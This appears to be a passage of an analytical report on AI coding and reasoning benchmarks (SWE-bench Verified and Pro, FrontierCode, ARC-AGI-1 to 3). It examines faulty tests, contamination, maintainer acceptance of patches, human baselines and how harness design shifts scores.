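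Scores rose more steeply on SWE-bench Pro. When Scale AI tested the leading models in September 2025, GPT-5 solved 23.3% of the public tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 23.1%. In June 2026 Anthropic reported 80.3% for Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. These scores are not strictly comparable, because Scale AI ran every model in the same harness, SWE-Agent, while Anthropic reported the score for its own model. Some of the 57-point gain may come from a better harness. CAIS removes this effect from its own comparisons by running all models in one plain harness, Terminus-2.

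SWE-bench Pro still separated the leading models in June. The Decoder reports scores of 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 54.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the range across four strong models was 26 points. The benchmark has other faults, but it was not saturated in the sense used here.

Models scored lower on the private start-up code from the beginning. On the *SWE-Bench Pro* results page from Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on public code and 17.8% on private code, while GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%. Scale Labs reads this drop as evidence that unseen code is a more realistic test, but the comparison can't rule out that the start-ups' code is simply harder.

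### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Progress on Verified had slowed, so OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It selected the 138 problems that o3, one of its 2025 models, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required an implementation detail not given in the issue. One task is to improve pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task's hidden tests call a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct solution fails if it gives the function any other name.

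In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests covered work that the description left out. For example, one pull request for SymPy, an algebra library, fixed three issues. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often fixed the described issue and still failed. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI picked because a strong model kept failing them. Unfair tests can cause such failures, so they will be much more common among the audited problems than in the rest of the benchmark. o3 consistently solved the other 362 problems, so their tests accept at least one solution. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of all 500. If 59.4% of the whole benchmark rejected correct solutions, scores much above 41% would have been very hard to reach, but models were already getting them in early 2025.

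The 16.4% mainly covers tests that are too strict. The audit was poorly suited to finding tests that are too lenient, because a model passes those, which keeps the problem out of the group of 138.

In a smaller check, METR asked maintainers to review 31 AI-written patches (changes to the code) that had failed the tests. The patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found a patch that the tests had wrongly rejected for only one of them. This finding and OpenAI's can both be true, because a patch can fail an unfair test and also be bad. METR's maintainers were strict, rejecting about a third of the human-written patches. Still, their verdicts suggest that fairer tests would not have turned most of the failures of 2024 and 2025 into passes.

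OpenAI's other complaint was contamination. It had GPT-5 question the three models that could write out original fixes from memory. GPT-5 had the task, the fix and the tests, and 15 turns to vary its questions. One judging model rated how much the model being questioned had revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. OpenAI's staff then read the strongest cases. The company published examples but no rate, so the exercise shows that every model tested had memorised some tasks, but not how many.

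### Scores above the ceiling

If nobody could solve the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score on Verified would be 83.6%. A system that scores 96 to 97% has solved 480 to 485 problems, including at least 62 of the faulty ones.

Part of the explanation is that a faulty problem may still be solvable. OpenAI calls such problems "extremely difficult or impossible" and concedes that some models might guess the name `get_annotation`. A model trained on a lot of pylint's code can partly predict how pylint's developers name things. The engineers may also have judged some problems too harshly.

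Memory is probably a larger part. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one, from Django, the tests require a setting called `edit_only` that the issue does not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had introduced this setting around version 4.1, and the model added it. This differs somewhat from memorising the benchmark, because an experienced Django developer might have remembered the setting from the release notes. But a programmer fixing a new fault cannot draw on the project's later history as GPT-5.2 did.

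The harness could also leak answers if it lets a system search the web during the test, because the original fixes are public. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which describes a newer benchmark discussed below, says that runs flagged for unfair internet use score zero.

Nobody has measured how much each of these contributes, but points gained above about 84% depend heavily on guessing or remembering hidden requirements, so they are weak evidence of skill at repair. A model could score 97% instead of 84% without being any better at debugging if it had been trained on more text about these 12 projects.

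### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI advised other developers to move to SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew the advice later that year in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

The audit began with an automatic filter that checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for every task, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. In one review, AI agents with access to the project's code ran the tests and investigated why models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the set. In the other, five experienced engineers judged each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so any faults there are missing from both counts.

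Faulty tasks can raise or lower scores, so a figure of 30% broken does not put the ceiling at 70%. Overly strict tests and incomplete or misleading instructions lower scores. Weak tests, which check too little of the requested feature, raise them by letting incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Excluding those tasks leaves about 180 by the engineers' count, or 170 by the agents', in which the main fault makes a correct solution fail or misleads the system.

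| Task set and reviewers | Tasks with faults that lower scores | Ceiling if nobody can solve them | Best score found | Faulty tasks the best system must have solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified (500 tasks), engineers | 82 | 83.6% | 96 to 97%, August 2026 | at least 62 |
| Pro, public (731 tasks), engineers | about 180 | about 75% | 80.3%, June 2026 | at least 36 |
| Pro, public (731 tasks), AI agents and a researcher | about 170 | about 77% | 80.3%, June 2026 | at least 26 |

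The ceilings in the table are rough because a task can have more than one fault, but an outside estimate is close to them. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24% of the cases unsolvable, either because the issue was ambiguous or because the tests were too narrow. That would put the ceiling between 76% and 85%. Fable 5's score of 80.3% falls within this range, so on Pro, too, there may be little room for legitimate improvement on the best score, although the scores below it are still far apart.

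Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already lost confidence in Pro and removed it from its index of coding agents in mid-June 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI did not recommend a replacement this time and called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers. Newer tests have been taking Pro's place. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz lists results for Claude Fable 5.2, including 74.3% on DeepSWE v1.1 and 67.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. As with MMLU, developers may stop publishing the score that would settle the forecast.

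### What "expert level" could mean here

Neither of OpenAI's audits includes a score for expert humans. Several stand-ins are possible, and they give very different answers.

Humans score 100% on SWE-bench if the original fixes count as their answers, since a person fixed every issue in the benchmark and those fixes pass all the tests. AI systems have not matched that score, but the comparison favors humans. The tests came with the fix, often in the same pull request, so they check for names and details that the fix's author had chosen. The author could also discuss the change with the maintainers and revise it, whereas a model gets the issue text and one submission.

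A fairer comparison would use a skilled engineer from outside the project who works under the model's conditions. OpenAI considers the 82 faulty problems in Verified close to impossible for any human as well. An engineer who solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%, and a real engineer would make some mistakes on the sound ones. Claude Opus 4.5 was within 3 points of that figure in November 2025, and the scores reported for mid-2026 are well above it. So the best systems have probably overtaken an outside engineer on Verified. This conclusion is inferred from the audit rather than measured, and it depends on how long the engineer may take. A fix is only about 17 lines long, so a patient engineer could check it thoroughly before submitting.

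The same reasoning gives a lower bar for SWE-bench Pro, about 75 to 77% by OpenAI's counts, and Fable 5 scores above it. The inference is less certain here because the tasks are larger, and an engineer new to a project is more likely to make a mistake in a change that spans four files.

In real projects, maintainers decide whether to accept a programmer's change. The hidden tests are only a substitute for that judgement, and a poor one if maintainers would reject much of the code that passes.

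### Would maintainers accept the code?

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in Verified: scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; Sphinx, which builds documentation; and pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 patches written for 95 tasks by five models released in 2024 and 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers accepted each patch or asked for changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They reviewed much as they would at work, except that METR told them not to insist on new tests, which favoured the models.

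Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches. The projects had merged all of them, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore reports the models' results as a share of that rate. If maintainers would accept a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

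METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty in the human rate. With only 47 patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. An adjusted score of 50% would become 62% if the human rate were 55%, and 42% if it were 81%. "Roughly half" is therefore not a precise figure, though the gap between tests and maintainers would remain at either rate.

The maintainers' reasons ranged from poor style to patches that broke other code or did not solve the issue. If a patch passes the tests without solving the issue, the tests were too lenient, a flaw that OpenAI's audit of Verified was not designed to catch. Over time, the Claude models' failures shifted from faulty code to code that worked but was badly written. GPT-5's code was noticeably lower in quality than the Claude models' code.

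The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again, so METR does not claim that they were incapable of writing acceptable code. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and the results may not hold for its successors. METR also found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it regards this as weak evidence. When it included only models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

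The size of the gap between benchmark scores and mergeable repairs matters to anyone using SWE-bench to measure expert ability. A model that scored 80% on Verified in 2025 could not be expected to produce mergeable repairs for close to 80% of issues.

### FrontierCode: scoring what maintainers want

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark that tries to measure directly whether code is good enough to merge. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks drawn from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each.

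Every task has a list of criteria, and the maintainer marks some of them as blockers, which must be met for the change to be merged. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets, including lesser ones such as readability. Each model attempts each task five times, and the published score is the average at its best reasoning effort.

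Several of the checks address weaknesses of SWE-bench. A language model adapts the tests to the names that a solution uses, so that the solution doesn't fail over a function name, as in the pylint task. Any tests that the system writes must fail on the old code, which shows that they detect the fault. Other checks limit which files the system may change and by how much. A language model grades qualities such as style.

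One task shows how demanding this can be. A C++ project needed a new function to handle all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the function, but for multi-line warnings it sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The output on the screen was the same, but a later change to the function would affect only part of the message. The maintainer had decided that this flaw was enough to reject a solution, so it scored zero. Many programmers would agree with the maintainer, though some would accept the code with a comment.

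In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks, 13.4%, and scored 51.8% on all 150. A day later, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, which scored 29.3% according to The Decoder. That score is apparently for the same 50 tasks, since The Decoder also lists Opus 4.8 at 13.4%.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder edition on 27 October. Its tasks come from 55% more projects than before and have 43% more blockers. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files. The new edition also puts more weight on thoroughness. If an issue describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part of the code, a good solution fixes both. Cognition published these scores for eight models, each at its best reasoning effort:

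| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

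The eight models scored within 11 points of each other on version 1.1 but are spread over 28 points on version 2.0. This suggests version 1.1 had begun to distinguish models less well at scores around 50%, far below any plausible ceiling. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, three weeks after version 2.0, in a larger version called Astra and a cheaper one called Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol came within 0.5 points of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost. Both ran at maximum reasoning effort, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

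These numbers warrant caution. Cognition has a commercial interest in arguing that coding agents still need work, and it keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't audit them as OpenAI audited SWE-bench. Its main claim about accuracy is also unclear. Lu and colleagues write in one place that FrontierCode has 81% fewer false positives (wrong solutions that pass) than SWE-bench Pro, and in another that it has 81% fewer misclassifications of all kinds than other leading benchmarks.

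FrontierCode doesn't show how AI systems compare with experts either. Cognition's researchers solved a random selection of the original tasks to check that the instructions were clear and the grading fair, but Lu and colleagues give no scores for these attempts. A good engineer from outside the project would probably score well below 100%, because the blockers reflect what one maintainer wants, and METR's reviewers rejected nearly a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. Without an expert score, 45.5% could be half of what an expert would achieve or most of it.

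## ARC-AGI: puzzles and games easy for people

The ARC-AGI series is designed to require as little prior knowledge as possible, unlike SWE-bench, which rewards knowledge of software that programmers build up over years. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019 alongside his paper "On the Measure of Intelligence", which treats intelligence as how efficiently someone learns a new skill. By that standard, a program that plays Go very well after millions of practice games may have shown little intelligence compared with a person who grasps an unfamiliar game in five minutes.

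A test of this kind needs tasks that nobody can prepare for, so each ARC-AGI task has its own rule that the solver must discover. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the latest version, lists the prior knowledge a solver may use: the understanding that objects persist and move as wholes, some geometry, everyday physics such as gravity, and the idea that some things pursue goals.

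### One puzzle, worked through

The puzzle below is made up, but it uses a rule that Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes as typical. Each number stands for a colour, and 0 is an empty cell.

```
             Input        Output

Example 1    2 2 0 0      2 2 0 0
             2 0 0 0      2 0 0 0
             0 0 0 1      0 0 0 0
             0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0

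Example 2    2 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
             0 0 1 0      0 0 1 0
             0 0 1 0      0 0 1 0
             0 0 1 1      0 0 1 1

Test         2 0 0 3      ?
             2 0 3 3
             0 0 3 0
             1 0 0 0
```

From Example 1 alone, the rule could be to keep colour 2, the shape in the top left corner, or the larger shape. In Example 2, the shape in the top left corner has colour 2 and disappears, so only the size rule fits both examples. The shapes in the test grid have two, four and one cells, so the correct answer keeps the four cells of colour 3 and empties the rest, although colour 3 appears in neither example.

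The solver has to produce the whole output grid, which can have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. ARC-AGI-2 keeps this format but often combines several interacting rules, or uses a small symbol in the grid as an instruction for the rest of the grid. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people need about 30 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

### What people score on the puzzles

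When ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2, it published two human scores from the same study of more than 400 people. The average tester scored 60%. The "human panel" scored 100%, because each puzzle in the evaluation sets was solved by at least two testers within two attempts. The leaderboard uses the panel score for "humans". In February 2026, Land's purpose-built system scored 72.9%, about 13 points above the average tester but 27 points below the panel.

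The two human scores are also far apart on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, where the panel scored 98% and the average tester 64.2%. The two people who scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles were far better than average, so their results are a poor guide to what most people can do.

ARC Prize paid testers $115 to $150 to attend and $5 for each puzzle they solved, which came to $17 per puzzle. It thinks the real limit is closer to $2 to $5 per puzzle, since much of the money was spent on getting people to the sessions.

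| Version | Hidden test sets | What the score measures | Human results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 100 puzzles semi-private, 100 private | Correct grids, two attempts | Average 64.2%, panel 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 120 puzzles semi-private, 120 private | Correct grids, two attempts | Average 60%, panel 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 55 games semi-private, 55 private | Levels completed and number of actions, compared with people | At least two of ten people completed every game |

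ARC-AGI-2 also has 120 public evaluation puzzles and 1,000 for training, and ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public demonstration games.

None of these people were experts, because ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for machines. The forecast's phrase "expert humans" therefore has no obvious meaning here. It could refer to unusually good puzzle solvers, but ARC Prize has published individual scores for only two such people, both on the easiest version. That leaves two comparisons for AI systems, with the average tester and with the panel.

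### ARC-AGI-1: o3 and the 98.5% line

Language models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1 for four years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). Purpose-built programs did better. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of ways to combine hand-written operations.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored much higher than earlier models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% for a run that used 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on the public training puzzles, and later confirmed that it released a different version.

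The cost of these runs is uncertain. In its 2025 announcement, ARC Prize listed the cheaper run at $200 per puzzle. At that price, 100 puzzles would cost $20,000, twice the limit, so ARC Prize must have used different prices for the two figures. If cost rose in proportion to computing, the larger run would have cost about $34,000 per puzzle. Even the cheaper run cost more than ten times as much per puzzle as ARC Prize paid its human testers.

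By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 98.5%, and no model on ARC Prize's *Results* page has scored higher since. Ten models on ARC Prize's November list share exactly that score, and ARC Prize does not explain why.

The semi-private set has 100 puzzles, so a model that scored 98.5% lost one and a half points. If ten strong models were making occasional random mistakes, some should have scored 99% or 100%. Their scores on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles range from 89.2% to 95.8%, so the ten are not equally good.

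Nineteen models on the list scored above 94% on ARC-AGI-1, and all their scores end in .5. A half point usually means that a model solved one of two test grids in a puzzle. Most likely, all nineteen miss the same grid, and the top ten also lose another point in the same place.

Shared failures could come from unusually hard puzzles or from mistakes in the official answers. Mistakes seem more likely, because the same models solve around 90% or more of the harder edition. ARC Prize has said that two attempts help catch ambiguity and mistakes in its puzzles, and that it is more confident in the quality of ARC-AGI-2 than of ARC-AGI-1. The real ceiling of ARC-AGI-1 is therefore probably 98.5%. Comparing which grids the ten models miss would settle the question, but the list includes only totals.

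### ARC-AGI-2: from 3% to 95.8%

OpenAI's high score on the old ARC-AGI puzzles barely carried over to ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize estimated that the cheaper o3 run, which had scored 75.7% on the old puzzles, would score about 4% on the new ones. The best systems on the leaderboard still scored about 3% in May 2025.

GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 54.2% by February 2026, close to the average tester's 60%. Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% in June, GPT-5.6 92.5% in July and GPT-6 95.0% in September. GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% on 17 November. The best score rose from 3% to 95% in about sixteen months.

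GPT-6.2's score of 95.8% is equivalent to missing five of 120 puzzles. At least two people solved each of those puzzles, so the highest achievable score should be close to 100%. GPT-6.2 scores far above the average tester and slightly below the panel. The leading models' scores are too close together for the benchmark to rank them. The scores also don't show how much of the models' performance came from training on the puzzle format.

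### Small systems and refinement loops

ARC Prize runs its offline contests on the Kaggle platform, and in 2025 it gave each submission about $50 worth of computing. A team from the chip maker NVIDIA won that year with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, using a model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards. The team trained the model on artificially generated puzzles and let it adjust itself to each new puzzle before answering. The grand prize required 85%, and no team won it in 2024 or 2025.

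In its review of the 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) emphasised "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly proposes a rule or an answer, checks it and improves it. ARC puzzles suit this method because every puzzle comes with solved examples. A system that has written a small program for the rule can immediately test it on those examples.

*ARC Prize 2025* describes the different versions of the idea that won the contest's paper prizes. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has only about 7 million parameters, repeatedly revises a draft answer and a set of working notes. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. SOAR has a language model write candidate programs and then trains the model on the record of its own search, which brought it to 52% on ARC-AGI-1. CompressARC learns only from the puzzle it is solving and still solved 20 to 34% of ARC-AGI-1.

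Cognizant went further in September 2026 with a 75-million-parameter model that solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Training the model and producing the answers took just over four hours on one graphics processor. o3 made headlines with about the same score, but on the semi-private puzzles.

On ARC-AGI-2, however, Cognizant's model solved only about 17%. The Tiny Recursive Model also lost most of its score, whereas the ten models with 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 lost only 3 to 9 points. A specialised system can do well on ARC-AGI-1 with methods that generalise poorly, which is a reason to treat a high score there as weak evidence of general ability.

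### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. ARC Prize tested every game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them completed all its levels the first time they played it. Automated checks ensured that pressing buttons at random would almost never win. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and are designed to work differently, so practice on the public games should help little.

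The score depends on how many actions a system needs as well as on whether it wins. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions. The human baseline $h$ is the number that the middle person needed or, if two people share the middle, the higher of their two numbers. If the system needs $a$ actions, the paper gives its score for the level as

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

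A system that needs as many actions as the baseline gets 100% for the level. One that needs twice as many gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The limit of 1.15 keeps a lucky shortcut from counting too much. As printed, the formula would allow a level score of 132%, because it squares after applying the limit, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels, level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on. If a system completes the first $k$ levels, its score for the game is

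$$E = \min\left(\frac{1+2+\dots+k}{1+2+\dots+n},\ \frac{1\cdot S_1+2\cdot S_2+\dots+n\cdot S_n}{1+2+\dots+n}\right)$$

where a level that it does not complete scores zero. Suppose a system matches the human baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and never completes the fifth. It earns 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 = 7 out of 15, or 47%. The first term in the formula stops a system from making up for missing levels by being very quick on the others. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

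A score of 100% therefore requires a system to finish every level of every game, using about as few actions overall as the baseline. It can take slightly more actions than the baseline on some levels if it takes fewer on others.

### The human score on the games

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two scores measure different things. The 100% means that some people completed every game, while the 0.26% takes the number of actions into account.

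An ordinary person's score under the formula is much lower than 100%. Someone who needs 41% more actions than the baseline gets only half the credit for a level, and someone who gives up gets no credit for the remaining levels. OpenAI estimated from the official records of play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI was arguing that ARC Prize's test treated its models unfairly, so it had an interest in a low human figure, but the scoring rule makes a figure near 48% plausible. The newsletter writer Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%, but he gave no source.

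The baseline sets a higher standard than the average tester's performance because it excludes everyone who failed to complete the level. The testers were members of the public, though, and ARC Prize did not select the roughly 500 people it tested for skill at puzzles.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% or 99.9%

The paper lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model at launch in March 2026, with a score of 0.50% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% that spring. Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%.

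GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on 9 July. Fifteen days later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and solved five games that no model had solved before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed the jump to better reasoning.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, and ARC Prize published two sets of results for it. Astra's best score on the semi-private games was 62.7% with the "Standard" harness and 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter" harness. The model and the games were the same, but the harnesses, the software connecting them, handled the model's memory differently.

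### How the harnesses differ

A language model normally retains nothing between requests, so the harness has to resend any earlier information the model needs. Modern models also produce private reasoning before a visible reply. ARC Prize's original set-up kept only the visible reply and discarded the private reasoning after every action. When the record of a game grew beyond 175,000 characters, the set-up also dropped the oldest part.

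OpenAI complained about this in July, before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol with two changes. The model kept its private reasoning from turn to turn, and a summary replaced old parts of the record, which OpenAI calls compaction. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

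ARC Prize replied that it tests every model in the same way, without company-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair. The Decoder asked whether ARC Prize had used an older type of connection to OpenAI's models that lacked features the connection to Claude already offered, which would have made the test less neutral than it looked.

For Astra, ARC Prize ran both set-ups. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the private reasoning and uses compaction, as OpenAI had wanted. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at every reasoning effort:

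| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

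Reasoning effort hardly affects scores with the adapter but matters a great deal with the standard harness, where Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness preserves. If so, much of the low score comes from lost memory rather than an inability to work out the games.

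The adapter runs were also cheaper, but they still cost far more than human testers. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they completed it.

### Which score is the true one

ARC Prize defends the standard harness on the grounds that it gives every model the same simple interface and all the information it needs to win. The model has to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should manage under these conditions. The shared interface also makes scores comparable between developers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although those scores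 came from different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

ARC Prize also had a good reason to distrust harnesses in general. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around a few public games. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The high score on the first game therefore reflected the researchers' understanding of that game rather than the model's ability to learn on its own.

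The argument for the adapter is that it adds no hints about games and no special tools, only the memory functions that OpenAI offers to every customer and uses in ChatGPT and its coding product. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning, so removing it tests them under a limit that users can avoid. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's records rely on "heavy prompt optimization", but nothing in ARC Prize's description of the adapter supports this for ARC-AGI-3. The article's other objection, that rival developers cannot use the adapter, is fair. Companies manage memory in different ways, so a gap between two adapter scores may come from the memory software rather than the models.

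The standard harness is better for ranking models, provided that the connection treats them alike, but the adapter allows a fairer comparison with people, because ARC Prize's human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Since the forecast is about AI systems matching people, the 99.9% score is more relevant, though it isn't a fair measure of progress over models tested in the standard harness.

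In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had surpassed human parity by the benchmark's measure. It had expected that machines would still need much more trial and error than people to win. Instead, once the leading models have figured out how a game works, they usually play it about as efficiently as a person. Even the 62.7% is above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester, although that estimate is for the easier public games.

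Scores from outside harnesses are much weaker evidence. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that an agent running on GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the 25 public games. ARC Prize never counts public games, and it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. Strands Agents, the maker of another harness, reports 99.95% for Opus 5, compared with the official 30.16%. These results show that a better harness can raise scores greatly, but they can't be compared with ARC Prize's own tests on hidden games.

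### The harness behind the later scores

ARC Prize said in September that it would report both harnesses on its leaderboard and label them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that its results use either one. The *Results* page, however, has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 and no labels. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which can only be the adapter result. For most later models, the harness is unknown:

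| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-3 score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 7.78% | Standard |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 30.16% | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September 2026 | 62.7% | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September 2026 | 99.95% | Provider Adapter |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 35.00% | Not stated |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | 10.05% | Not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September 2026 | 72.44% | Not stated |
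| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September 2026 | 96.37% | Not stated |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October 2026 | 2.82% | Not stated |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 97.46% | Not stated |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 17 October 2026 | 5.81% | Not stated |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November 2026 | 2.55% | Not stated |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | 99.09% | Not stated |
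| GPT-6.2 | 17 November 2026 | 100.00% | Not stated |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that ARC Prize confirmed GPT-6.2's perfect score, but it also doesn't name the harness. The *Results* page used the adapter score for GPT-6, so it probably did the same for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2. There is less evidence about which score it used for Google's and Anthropic's models. Fable 5.2's 97.72% could be a standard score, which would make it a huge advance on Opus 5, or an adapter score, which would make the advance smaller.

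ARC Prize has not yet labeled these results, so the highest score known to come from the standard harness is Astra's 62.7%. The main evidence for human parity on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore Astra's adapter run, and it is uncertain how strongly the November scores support the claim.

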